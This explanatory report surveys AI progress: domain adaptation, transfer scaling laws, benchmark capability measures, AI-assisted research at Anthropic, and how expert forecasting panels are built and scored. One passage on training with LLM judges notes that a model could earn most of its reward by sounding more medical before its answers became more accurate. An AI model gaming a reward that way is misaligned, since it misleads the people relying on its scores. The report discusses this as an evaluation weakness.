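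In their best-known result, the researchers trained a model to identify the role of each sentence in a medical abstract. About 180,000 labelled examples were available, but they kept only 500 labels and used the rest of the text without labels. The model scored 83.4, which is 95% of the 87.8 that their best model reached with every label. RoBERTa without any continued pretraining scored 79.3 with the same 500 labels, or 90% of the full result. Most of the performance therefore came from general pretraining, and the additional pretraining on unlabelled medical text closed about half of the remaining gap.

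### Speech recognition from ten minutes of labels

The reduction in labelled data was larger for speech. wav2vec 2.0, also from 2020, converts audio into a sequence of features, hides some of them, and trains on a contrastive task, picking the correct sound unit for each gap from among distractors. It learns the sound units during the same training. After fine-tuning on one hour of transcribed speech, it beat the best earlier result obtained with 100 hours.

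*data2vec* (2022), which introduced a later method, lists results for the smaller version of wav2vec 2.0. Both systems learned from 960 hours of untranscribed English audiobooks. The results are word error rates on clear recordings and on more difficult ones. A word error rate is roughly the number of wrong, missing or added words per hundred words spoken.

| Transcribed audio | wav2vec 2.0, clear | wav2vec 2.0, difficult | data2vec, clear | data2vec, difficult |
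|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 9.1 | 15.6 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| 1 hour | 5.5 | 11.3 | 4.6 | 9.1 |
| 10 hours | 4.3 | 9.5 | 3.9 | 8.1 |

With 100 hours of transcripts, wav2vec 2.0 made 3.4 errors per hundred words on the clear recordings. Cutting the transcripts by a factor of 600 therefore less than tripled its errors. Irpan had expected the need for labels to slow AI progress, but speech recognition had come to need far fewer of them.

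However, both systems had information about English beyond the ten minutes of transcripts. They used a simple language model, based on sequences of up to four words, to choose between possible transcripts. Their untranscribed audio also came from the same collection as the test recordings. A team working on a language with few recordings and little written text would have neither advantage.

### Medical language models

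Language models have changed a great deal since RoBERTa, and continued pretraining now has to improve on models already trained on much of the internet. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, compared ten medical language models with the general models they came from. They chose the best prompt for each model separately and checked whether each difference could be due to chance.

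When the prompt included three worked examples, the medical models did significantly better on questions about clinical notes in 26.7% of comparisons and significantly worse in 56.7%. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the work, covered seven models and mostly exam-style questions. The medical models were better in 12.1% of its comparisons, tied in 49.8% and worse in 38.2%. Jeong and colleagues did find a gain on questions of medical knowledge after supervised fine-tuning, but it averaged only 1.6 percentage points.

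They also showed that researchers can easily overestimate the benefit. When they gave every model the same prompt and skipped the significance tests, medical training looked much more useful. The comparison isn't a pure test of unlabelled data, though, because the developers of some medical models had also trained them on exam questions with answers.

Adapting models to German medicine gave better results. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, had no large German medical corpus, so they built one. They had a language model sort about 260,000 German web pages into medical and non-medical, trained a small classifier on its decisions, and ran the classifier on 428 million pages. This gave them 7.3 million medical documents with 5.1 billion words. They continued training three models on these documents and then merged each adapted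 model with its original version. The table gives average accuracy on four German medical exams.

| Model | Original | After continued pretraining | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 49.7% | 56.3% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 59.1% | 64.9% | 65.3% |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion weights | 71.9% | 73.5% | 74.9% |

The smaller models gained about six points, far more than would be expected from Jeong and colleagues' results. The most likely reason is that the general models had seen less German medical text. Much of the English adaptation data came from PubMed, a public database of biomedical papers, and Jeong and colleagues point out that the general models may already have trained on the same articles. This fits the 2020 experiments, where continued training gave no gain on news topics and larger gains on scientific text. Another possible reason is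 that the German exams used a standard prompt with one example, so some of the gain might disappear if each model had its own best prompt.

Even after adaptation, neither 7-billion-weight model matched the original 24-billion-weight model. A hospital would do better to prompt the larger model than to adapt a smaller one, unless privacy rules or limited hardware prevent it from using the larger model. Newer general models can also outperform larger specialised ones. Jeong and colleagues note that, on a public leaderboard of medical questions, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and no medical adaptation outranked a 70-billion-weight medical model built on the previous generation of Llama.

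Law shows some benefit as well. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Malaquias Junior and colleagues continued training models of 1.5 to 14 billion weights on Portuguese legal, medical and accounting texts. The specialised models had lower perplexity on multiple-choice questions than the general ones at every size, but lower perplexity doesn't always mean more correct answers.

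*MedLLM* (2026) gives an extreme example of this problem. Continued training halved a very small model's perplexity on medical text within 10,000 steps. The model, which has 0.1 billion weights, still scored only 27.9% on a four-option medical exam, where guessing would score 25%. It had learned what medical writing looks like, but very few of the facts the exam tests.

In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem in larger models. They saved 18 versions of each of eight Qwen models during training on German medical text. For each version, they measured exam accuracy and had another language model judge the quality of free-text answers. The judge's scores reached 90% of their eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while exam accuracy took 3.5 billion. The early gains were mostly in style, so stopping training early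 can produce a model that sounds like a doctor without knowing much more medicine than before. The difference in timing is uncertain, since only six models allowed a direct comparison (p = 0.06).

### Retinal images and gene clusters

RETFound's developers followed the usual pipeline, pretraining it first on 1.4 million ordinary photographs and then on 1.6 million unlabelled retinal images. *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model* estimates that the final training run on retinal photographs took two weeks on eight high-end processors and cost over $10,000.

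*Is an Ultra Large Natural Image-Based Foundation Model Superior* (2025) compares RETFound with DINOv2, a general vision network that Meta had pretrained on 142 million images. Hou, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned both networks on the same labelled data. DINOv2 was better at detecting diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage caused by diabetes, on all three datasets. On one of them it scored 0.906 against RETFound's 0.883, on the scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. But RETFound was better at predicting from a retinal image whether a patient would have heart failure within three years (0.796 against 0.771), and also at predicting heart attacks and strokes. These patterns held with only 10% of the labelled data.

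The result is plausible, because the signs of heart disease in a retina are subtle and ordinary photographs contain nothing like them. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the retinal images, because DINOv2 also had a different training objective and was trained on about a hundred times as many ordinary photographs.

*When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues, 2025) measured the benefit of pretraining in general separately from the benefit of pretraining on retinal images. On four eye-disease tasks, pretrained networks were on average 5 to 18 percentage points more accurate than networks trained from random weights. Retinal pretraining gave the best result only on grading the severity of diabetic retinopathy, where the best network reached 71.15% accuracy. On the other three tasks, small networks pretrained on ordinary photographs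 were as good or better.

The two studies compared different networks, which may explain why they seem to disagree about diabetic retinopathy. The best network in Isztl and colleagues' test was a version of RETFound trained with DINOv2's method, and the DINOv2 networks it beat were much smaller than the one that did best for Hou and colleagues. The training objective may therefore matter as much as the training images.

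Many domains don't have a million unlabelled examples. In *Data-Scarce, Multi-Granular, Multimodal* (2026), researchers continued training two existing models on 2,626 known biosynthetic gene clusters, groups of neighbouring genes that together produce a natural compound such as an antibiotic. One model, Kawano, got better at retrieving related clusters, with gains of 0.058 to 0.169 depending on the data split. The other, BiGCARP, did not improve consistently. The training data included the test clusters without their labels, so the gains on entirely new clusters could be smaller.

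### What a network forgets

Continued training can weaken a network's older abilities because it changes the weights that hold them. In the first German study, Doll and colleagues found that models trained on plain medical text partly lost the ability to follow instructions. Merging each adapted model with its original restored some of that ability but caused new problems. The original 7-billion-weight Mistral model mixed languages in 12 of 216 answers, while the adapted and merged version did so in 207. The Qwen model didn't have this problem. The merged 24-billion-weight model did better than its original on exams but worse on free-text answers, which were judged by a language model.

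Engineers can also reduce forgetting by mixing some general text into the domain data, which researchers call replay. Forgetting isn't inevitable. In their later study of eight Qwen models, Doll and colleagues tested the merged versions on general benchmarks and found no catastrophic forgetting. But a benchmark of general knowledge might not reveal a problem like language mixing, so a team has to test for the abilities its users need.

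### Adapting to one problem at a time

Test-time training adapts a network to each problem just before solving it. *One protein is all you need* (2024) uses this to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. One of the systems it improves, ESMFold, joins a protein language model to a separate network that predicts the shape.

For each new protein, the method hides random amino acids in the protein's sequence and trains the language model to predict them for a fixed number of steps, for example 30. It uses LoRA to limit how many weights are trained, and the part that predicts the shape stays frozen. After each step, the system predicts a shape and estimates its confidence, and the method keeps the prediction with the highest confidence. It resets the weights before the next protein, so forgetting can't build up.

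On 18 proteins that were difficult for ESMFold, the average TM-score, which is 1 for a perfect match with the true shape, rose from 0.465 to 0.505. Seven predictions improved significantly and two got worse. Some of the gain may come from having many attempts to choose from. Generating the same number of predictions by hiding parts of the sequence, without any training, raised the average to 0.486, about half as much as with training.

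Language models can use the same idea on a long document, because every token in the prompt is also a training target. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) updates a small set of weights as the model reads. On a benchmark of questions about long documents, this raised the score of an 8-billion-weight model by 5.6 points and that of a 7-billion-weight model by 3.7.

Some forms of test-time training still need labels, but only a few. *Few-shot Protein Fitness Prediction via In-context Learning and Test-time Training* (2025) trains a model for 25 steps on a handful of laboratory measurements of a protein's variants, predicts how well other variants work, and then discards the new weights.

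### Training on checked answers

A model can also produce its own training data. Suppose it writes 16 solutions to a programming problem, a computer runs them all against a set of tests, and four pass. The engineer fine-tunes the model on those four and repeats the process with the improved model. For a problem x and attempted solutions y₁ to y₁₆, the loss is

L = −Σ rᵢ log p(yᵢ | x)

where rᵢ is 1 if solution i passed and 0 if it failed.

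This method resembles next-token prediction and doesn't require anyone to write example solutions, but it isn't strictly self-supervised, because the r's come from a check outside the data, such as a set of tests, an answer key or a proof-checker. If the model writes fresh solutions before every update, each update on average moves the weights in the direction that most increases its chance of passing. This is the simplest form of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 or 0. If the engineer instead trains for a long time on one stored batch of correct solutions, the method is closer to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, though there is no sharp boundary between the two.

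The method can't learn from a problem that the model never solves, since every r is then zero. It also depends heavily on how answers are checked. Mathematicians can check formal proofs with Lean, but medicine has nothing comparable. According to Doll and colleagues, Wu and colleagues used a structured database of medical facts to generate and verify chains of reasoning, and medical experts then assessed a sample. Using a language model as the judge is cheaper but riskier. In the German experiments, the judge's scores rose mainly because the answers sounded more medical, so a model trained on those scores could earn most of its reward before its answers became more accurate. Scores based on detailed checklists written by doctors followed exam accuracy more closely.

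## How much reuse saves, and how much of the pace it explains

A team that starts from a trained network needs less data from its own field. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much less by training language models of many sizes to predict Python code. Some models started from random weights, while others had already learned from English text. For each pretrained model, the researchers worked out how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. They call this amount the effective data transferred, D_T, and it followed a simple formula:

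D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

Here D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and N is the number of weights, leaving out those that encode vocabulary and position. For the step from English to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. A model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python gives

D_T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 19,000 × 9.68 × 774 ≈ 142 million

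Pretraining on English was therefore worth about 142 million characters of Python, or 475 times what the team supplied. The curves Hernandez and colleagues measured give a factor of about 1,000 for the same case, so the formula can be wrong by a factor of two.

The small exponent on D_F means the advantage shrinks quickly as a team collects more data. With 3 million characters of Python, the same model gets only 72 times what the team supplied. With the original 300,000 characters, a model ten times larger gets about 1,140 times what the team supplied. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that making the model ten times larger helps about as much as collecting a hundred times more fine-tuning data. A hospital with a fixed archive would therefore gain whenever someone else releases a larger base network.

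But the base network has to be pretrained first, and the pretraining text in these experiments came to 24 billion characters, about 170 times the amount of Python it replaced in the worked example. A team that pretrained a network for a single use would save scarce data but use much more computation. Reuse saves money by spreading the cost of one pretraining run over many uses.

Pretraining on related material helped more. When half of the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, the formula's constants became k = 210,000 and α = 0.096, which raises the factor in the worked example from 475 to about 1,800. Hernandez and colleagues were surprised that the gain from related code wasn't larger.

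The formula holds only when fine-tuning data is scarce, which the researchers define as at most a tenth of the data a model needs to get within 1% of its best loss. With plentiful Python data, their smallest pretrained models did worse than models trained from scratch, and more data did not close the gap. They call this ossification because the pretrained weights seem to hinder new learning, though they did not check whether better tuning would prevent it. They tested only transformers and only one target, Python.

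Later work has changed the form of the scaling law more than its conclusion. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) predicts the loss directly from the number of pretraining steps and the amount of fine-tuning data. It also describes experiments on bilingual language models in which using a larger model helped more than pretraining for longer, and enlarging the small trainable parts used in methods such as LoRA helped little. Its literature review found few other studies of the question, so there is still no table of constants for medicine or law.

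### Working time and the Aurora weather model

Building a system takes working time as well as data. The best-known evidence on working time comes from *A foundation model for the Earth system* (Bodnar et al., *Nature*, 2025), which presented Aurora, a weather model with 1.3 billion weights. Bodnar and colleagues pretrained Aurora on a large and varied collection of weather and climate data. Small teams then fine-tuned it for separate tasks, including air pollution, ocean waves and the tracks of tropical cyclones. The experiments took around four to eight weeks, according to the journal's press summary on Nature Asia, while competing traditional models take years to develop. On ten-day weather forecasts, Aurora came out ahead on 92% of the targets.

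The apparent saving of more than 95%, from several years to eight weeks, combines the effect of reusing Aurora with the effect of switching to machine learning. Traditional weather models solve equations of physics, while Aurora learns from data. A small team might also need only a few months to train an AI model from scratch on wave data, in which case most of the saving would come from the switch to machine learning. A fair test of reuse would give two equal teams the same wave data but give only one of them Aurora's weights. According to the summary, Bodnar and colleagues also caution that the short schedule was possible only because traditional methods had already accumulated the data. A field without such data would have to collect it first.

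Other groups have since reused Aurora for tasks its developers did not train it for. *FlowDA* (2026) adapts it to data assimilation, the estimation of the atmosphere's present state from scattered observations. One version uses LoRA and retrains the input and output layers, training 37 million weights in total, under 3% of the size of the base model. *Xaurora* (2026) turns Aurora, which produces a single forecast, into a generative model that can produce many plausible ones. As with adapters and Flamingo, the new weights leave the original network's behaviour unchanged at first. Neither project reports a saving in staff time, but both show that outsiders can build on the published weights with fairly small changes.

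### Faster training without a better result

Some older experiments found that pretraining saved only training time. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (2018), He, Girshick and Dollár trained networks to find objects in photographs. Networks that started from random weights took much longer to train but became as accurate as networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This was still true with about 10,000 training images, less than a tenth of the full training set. But with 1,000 images, the network that started from random weights did much worse, scoring 3.5 on the benchmark's 100-point scale against 9.9 for the pretrained network.

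Raghu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) got a similar result for medicine in *Transfusion*. On large sets of retinal photographs and chest X-rays, ImageNet pretraining barely improved accuracy, and small, simple networks did about as well as the large standard ones. Networks that started from random weights with the same average and spread in each layer as the pretrained ones also trained faster, so some of the gain in speed had little to do with what the pretrained network had learned.

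These results cover one generation of pretrained networks, and newer ones look better. In Isztl and colleagues' 2025 tests on eye diseases, pretraining clearly raised accuracy. The old and new results can both be right if, as the law for Python suggests, pretraining acts like extra data, which helps little when a team already has enough. In He and colleagues' tests, the team's own data stopped being enough somewhere between 10,000 images and 1,000.

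Most benchmark forecasts are about the best score, which weakens the link between cheaper systems and faster progress. In a domain with plenty of data, reuse lets more teams reach a good score sooner without raising the best one. It can raise the best score where labels are scarce, or where a better base network adds something that no amount of the domain's own data would supply.

### General models that overtook specialised ones

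In several expensive cases, systems adapted to a particular domain lost their records within a year, which is evidence against adaptation being what drove progress. In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion weights trained on 363 billion tokens of financial text and a similar amount of general text. Bloomberg had set aside about 1.3 million processor-hours for it. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) then tested OpenAI's general model GPT-4 on the same kinds of task in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* GPT-4 correctly answered about 76% of multi-step questions about company reports, compared with 43% for BloombergGPT. Smaller models fine-tuned on labelled examples still beat GPT-4 on some other tasks, such as picking out the names of companies and people.

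Medicine had a similar case in the same year. Google had fine-tuned a language model into Med-PaLM 2, which scored 86.5% on a set of US medical exam questions. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) got 90.2% from GPT-4 without changing its weights. Their software found similar solved questions to put in the prompt, had the model reason in writing, and chose the most common answer from several runs with the options shuffled.

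Using GPT-4 is also reuse, but a definition that broad covers almost every AI system, which makes it hard to test whether reuse explains the fast progress. The narrower claim worth testing is that adapting networks to a domain, especially on unlabelled data, is the reason progress in that domain was so fast. There are other serious explanations for that speed.

### Observations that would separate the causes

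The possible causes usually act together, because a laboratory that trains a larger model also improves its methods and software. However, each cause would lead us to expect different results.

| Possible cause | What should follow if it drives the pace |
|---|---|
| Adapting networks to each domain | A domain's scores jump after work on that domain, while others stay flat |
| Larger pretraining runs | Most domains rise together when a new general model appears |
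| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Mathematics and programming pull ahead of domains without automatic checks |
| More computation at answer time | The same weights score higher when the model may reason longer or try again |
| Agent software | The same model scores higher with tools and lower without them |
| AI help with research | Methods improve faster than before, first at laboratories that use the strongest models internally |

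*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gave an early hint about the first two rows. It reports that a model's loss on kinds of text it was not trained on is higher than its loss on the training text by a roughly constant amount, so the two improve together. A better general model should therefore be better in nearly every domain, even those nobody worked on.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested something close to this on real models. They gave each model m a single capability number, C, and each benchmark b a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, and predicted every score from

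score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On their scale the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with difficulty 2.0 and slope 4, GPT-4 should score 17% and GPT-5 93%.

The researchers fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The single number explained 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for those with more than 25. So a model's results in other domains predict much of its result in a given one, consistent with the second row of the table.

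The 81% figure is weaker evidence than it appears. The data cover several years in which nearly all scores rose, and any two scores that rise over the same period will look related. Laboratories working on thirty domains separately, but at the same time, would produce much the same pattern. The benchmarks also lean towards mathematics and reasoning. A stricter test would compare models released within the same few months to see whether the one that leads in law also leads in reading scans.

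Claude models did better than their capability number predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated on code and Google on images. They also cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, which found that two numbers per model capture most of the variation. The first is general capability, and Burnham named the second "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with poor vision and mathematics. Work on particular domains therefore does move scores, but much less than the common trend does.

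### The MATH result taken apart

The MATH forecast that superforecasters missed so badly in 2022 is a rare case in which several causes can be seen separately. Google's Minerva, described in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022), solved 50% of MATH. The researchers took PaLM, a general language model, and continued its pretraining on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, keeping the notation that ordinary text-cleaning often strips out. To answer each problem, Minerva wrote many solutions and submitted the most common final answer. The researchers did this with models of three sizes.

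| Weights | PaLM | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Minerva is the best single case for the claim. Continued pretraining on unlabeled text from the domain raised the largest model's score from 8.8% to 33.6%. The smallest Minerva model beat a general model 67 times its size, and with one answer per problem it scored above the superforecasters' median forecast of about 13%.

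However, voting added another 17 points at the largest size. Increasing the model from 8 to 540 billion weights added 7 points without the mathematical text and almost 20 with it. Because these causes amplify each other, there is no unique way to divide the credit. The table also doesn't show what the forecasters left out. They may have underestimated continued pretraining, the size of the next model, or how much effort Google would put into mathematics.

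Voting is one of many ways to improve a finished model at little cost. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) collected others in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, including better prompts, access to tools, and software that lets a model work through a task as an agent. They measured each method by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement on a benchmark. Most of the methods had a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. Fine-tuning, where used, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These gains come from different models and benchmarks, so they shouldn't be multiplied together. But they show that a forecaster could have predicted the size of every training run exactly and still greatly underestimated the benchmark scores.

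### The faster trend since 2024

Ho and colleagues also used their capability numbers to estimate how much of the progress comes from larger training runs. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year. The researchers compared Llama models that share a training recipe but differ in size to estimate how much capability extra computation adds, and attributed the rest of the gain to better methods. If training computation had stayed the same, capability would still have risen by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half of the total. The plausible range is 0.1 to 0.5, or roughly a fifth to nine tenths of the total. The calculation counts only training computation, so any gain from longer reasoning at answer time is attributed to better methods.

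In the series, the best models gained 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards, almost twice as much. The procedure used to identify this change also indicated an acceleration 38% of the time on simulated data with no change of pace, so this result alone is weak evidence of a real acceleration.

Epoch AI's later analysis, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), supports this. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each of four measures and checked which best predicted the following months. For three of the measures (Epoch's capability index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score), two separate straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

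The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It came from WeirdML, where models write machine-learning code with only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI points out that laboratories have not trained models for such conditions, and that the three faster measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning because answers are easy to check. Only about a year of WeirdML results predate reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change. Even so, the result fits the pattern in the table's third row.

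It can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of computation at answer time, because laboratories expanded both in the same few months of 2024, and the models that make good use of long reasoning are the ones trained by reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, credits reinforcement learning and argues that the gain added almost nothing to computing costs. Time horizons had historically grown three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as computation. They then began doubling every three and a half months, or growing about elevenfold a year, while computing costs grew no faster than before. One could test the two causes by comparing a reasoning model with its base model, before reinforcement learning, using the same number of tokens per problem.

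Adapting networks to particular domains poorly explains why progress sped up in 2024, because the main methods date from 2019 to 2021 and have been in steady use since. They can help explain why progress was fast, but the speedup needs a cause that changed around 2024. Training on checked answers did change around then. Engineers usually apply it to a general model, so the model gets better at mathematics without anyone building a system specifically for mathematics.

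### AI help with AI research

The newest candidate explanation for the pace is AI assistance with research. A small METR team spent eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026 examining research at Anthropic, using internal data and about fifteen interviews with staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain this. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to AI assistance, and thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025.

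The comparison period falls almost entirely after the April 2024 bend, so this speed-up is in addition to the one from reasoning models.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of a 1.9-fold speedup, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, based on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capability index. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because competitors tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The result also depends partly on unreleased models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) observes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue for one sudden jump and an otherwise unchanged pace.

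Outsiders cannot check the 80% in the same way, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. They have instead asked whether it is plausible, by estimating how much help the pace of progress implies. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats capability as the product of training computation and the efficiency of the methods. If each used to contribute half of the growth, and only the methods have sped up, the methods must improve three times as fast for total growth to double. Improving methods takes both researchers' labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of that improvement grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range for this multiple is four to nine, rising to perhaps ten because the easier ideas run out sooner.

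Ten is far above most earlier estimates. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post written before Anthropic announced its Mythos model, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6. Anthropic has said that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred in July that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagreed. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve. These estimates cover different dates and different parts of the job, and people can badly misjudge how much a tool helps them.

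The labour needed is smaller if Anthropic also bought more computers for experiments, which METR's point about training computation doesn't rule out. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which progress grows as labour^0.55 × computation^0.45. In that model, tripling the rate of progress takes 7.4 times the labour if only labour grows, but three times the labour if experimental computation also triples. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to expand both, and that counting the extra computers cuts AI's share of the acceleration to below half.

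Part of this dispute is about what to hold fixed. If Anthropic bought the computers because AI had made its researchers faster, the purchase is an effect of AI help. Money for computers was also growing for other reasons. Todd (2026) estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Anthropic's internal records of whether experiments were delayed by a shortage of computers or of people could settle much of the question, but they are not public.

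AI help on this scale arrived too late to explain the older misses, since Minerva's result was in 2022 and the steeper trend began in 2024. But AI help matters for forecasts that come due from 2026 onwards, and specialists in AI forecasting had not expected it so soon. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's figures imply progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI help. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was under 4% even in their most aggressive forecasting model.

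## How expert panels forecast AI and how their forecasts are scored

People usually compare AI progress with forecasts from large panels. Many of these forecasts come from three projects: the AI Impacts surveys of researchers, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025. AI Impacts pays people for answering, while the XPT and LEAP also reward accuracy.

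### Who answers the questions

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times. The first three surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the fourth survey, from December 2024. The results came out in September 2026, when nearly two years of the forecast period had already passed.

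For the 2023 survey, the team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could contact who had recently published at six leading AI venues, up from two venues in earlier surveys. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on AI risk would have no special reason to reply. The team also paid respondents and sent many reminders. About 15% of those contacted took part, more than the roughly 10% expected from earlier research for such a large mailing.

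The 85% of researchers who did not respond may have different opinions. Researchers who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia were only 84% as likely as the average researcher to respond. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found that this group expected machines to outperform humans 11 years earlier than other respondents. A more representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. Sarma and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

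The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Only some of the experts specialised in AI, since the tournament also covered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade people who disagreed. They could revise their forecasts throughout.

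LEAP, from the same institute, asks the same people new questions about once a month. Tetlock and Karger count 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute invited highly cited researchers, staff at leading AI companies and think-tank researchers, among others. It also let them recommend more people, asking each for two they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

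A LEAP survey has five or six questions. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey. Superforecasters receive half as much and spend 90 minutes.

The institute also adjusts for who chose to take part. About 28% of the experts who responded had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that seeks the best ways to use resources to improve the world, compared with 14% of those invited. To correct for this alone, the institute would count each affiliated expert as half a person (14/28) and every other expert as 1.19 people (86/72). In practice, it adjusts for several characteristics at once, including employment at a top AI laboratory (18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents). The adjustments barely changed the results, but they cannot correct for characteristics that the institute did not record, such as how interesting an expert finds AI.

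### From one person's answers to a panel's date

The best-known question in the AI Impacts survey is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey calls high-level machine intelligence. The survey tells respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to assume that no major disruption slows science.

Suppose a respondent's three pairs of a year and a probability are 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. These were the median answers in 2023 among respondents who had to supply the years. The analysts then need a probability for every year in between, so they fit a gamma distribution, whose density t years from now is proportional to

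t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

They choose the shape k and the scale θ so that the curve closely fits the three answers. With k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 years, the probability that the event has happened is 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 88% after 50.

The fit is good, but a curve with two parameters cannot match every set of three answers. Adamczewski found a respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years and whose fitted curve gave 99.98%. The original method minimises squared differences between probabilities, so it counts this as a small error, even though the odds differ by a factor of several hundred. Adamczewski recommends a different measure of fit for this reason, although better curves made little difference to the combined forecast.

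Grace and colleagues average all respondents' probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. Using a median would give a different date, so it is inaccurate to call the headline date the one the median researcher expects, as people often do. The table shows the original answers from respondents who were asked for probabilities.

| Years from 2023 | 15th percentile of answers | Median answer | Mean answer | 85th percentile of answers |
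|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 10% | 18.3% | 50% |
| 20 | 4% | 30% | 34.7% | 75% |
| 40 | 10% | 50% | 54.6% | 95% |

If we draw straight lines between these points, the mean reaches 50% after about 35 years and the median after 40. The mean is higher because a minority of respondents gave high probabilities to early dates.

Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would let a few extreme answers largely determine the result. Among respondents who supplied years, the mean answer for a 90% chance was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50 years.

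Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 survey using medians and more flexible curves, and merged the question about tasks with a similar one about occupations, which asks when machines will be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, all tasks | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Original method, all occupations | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
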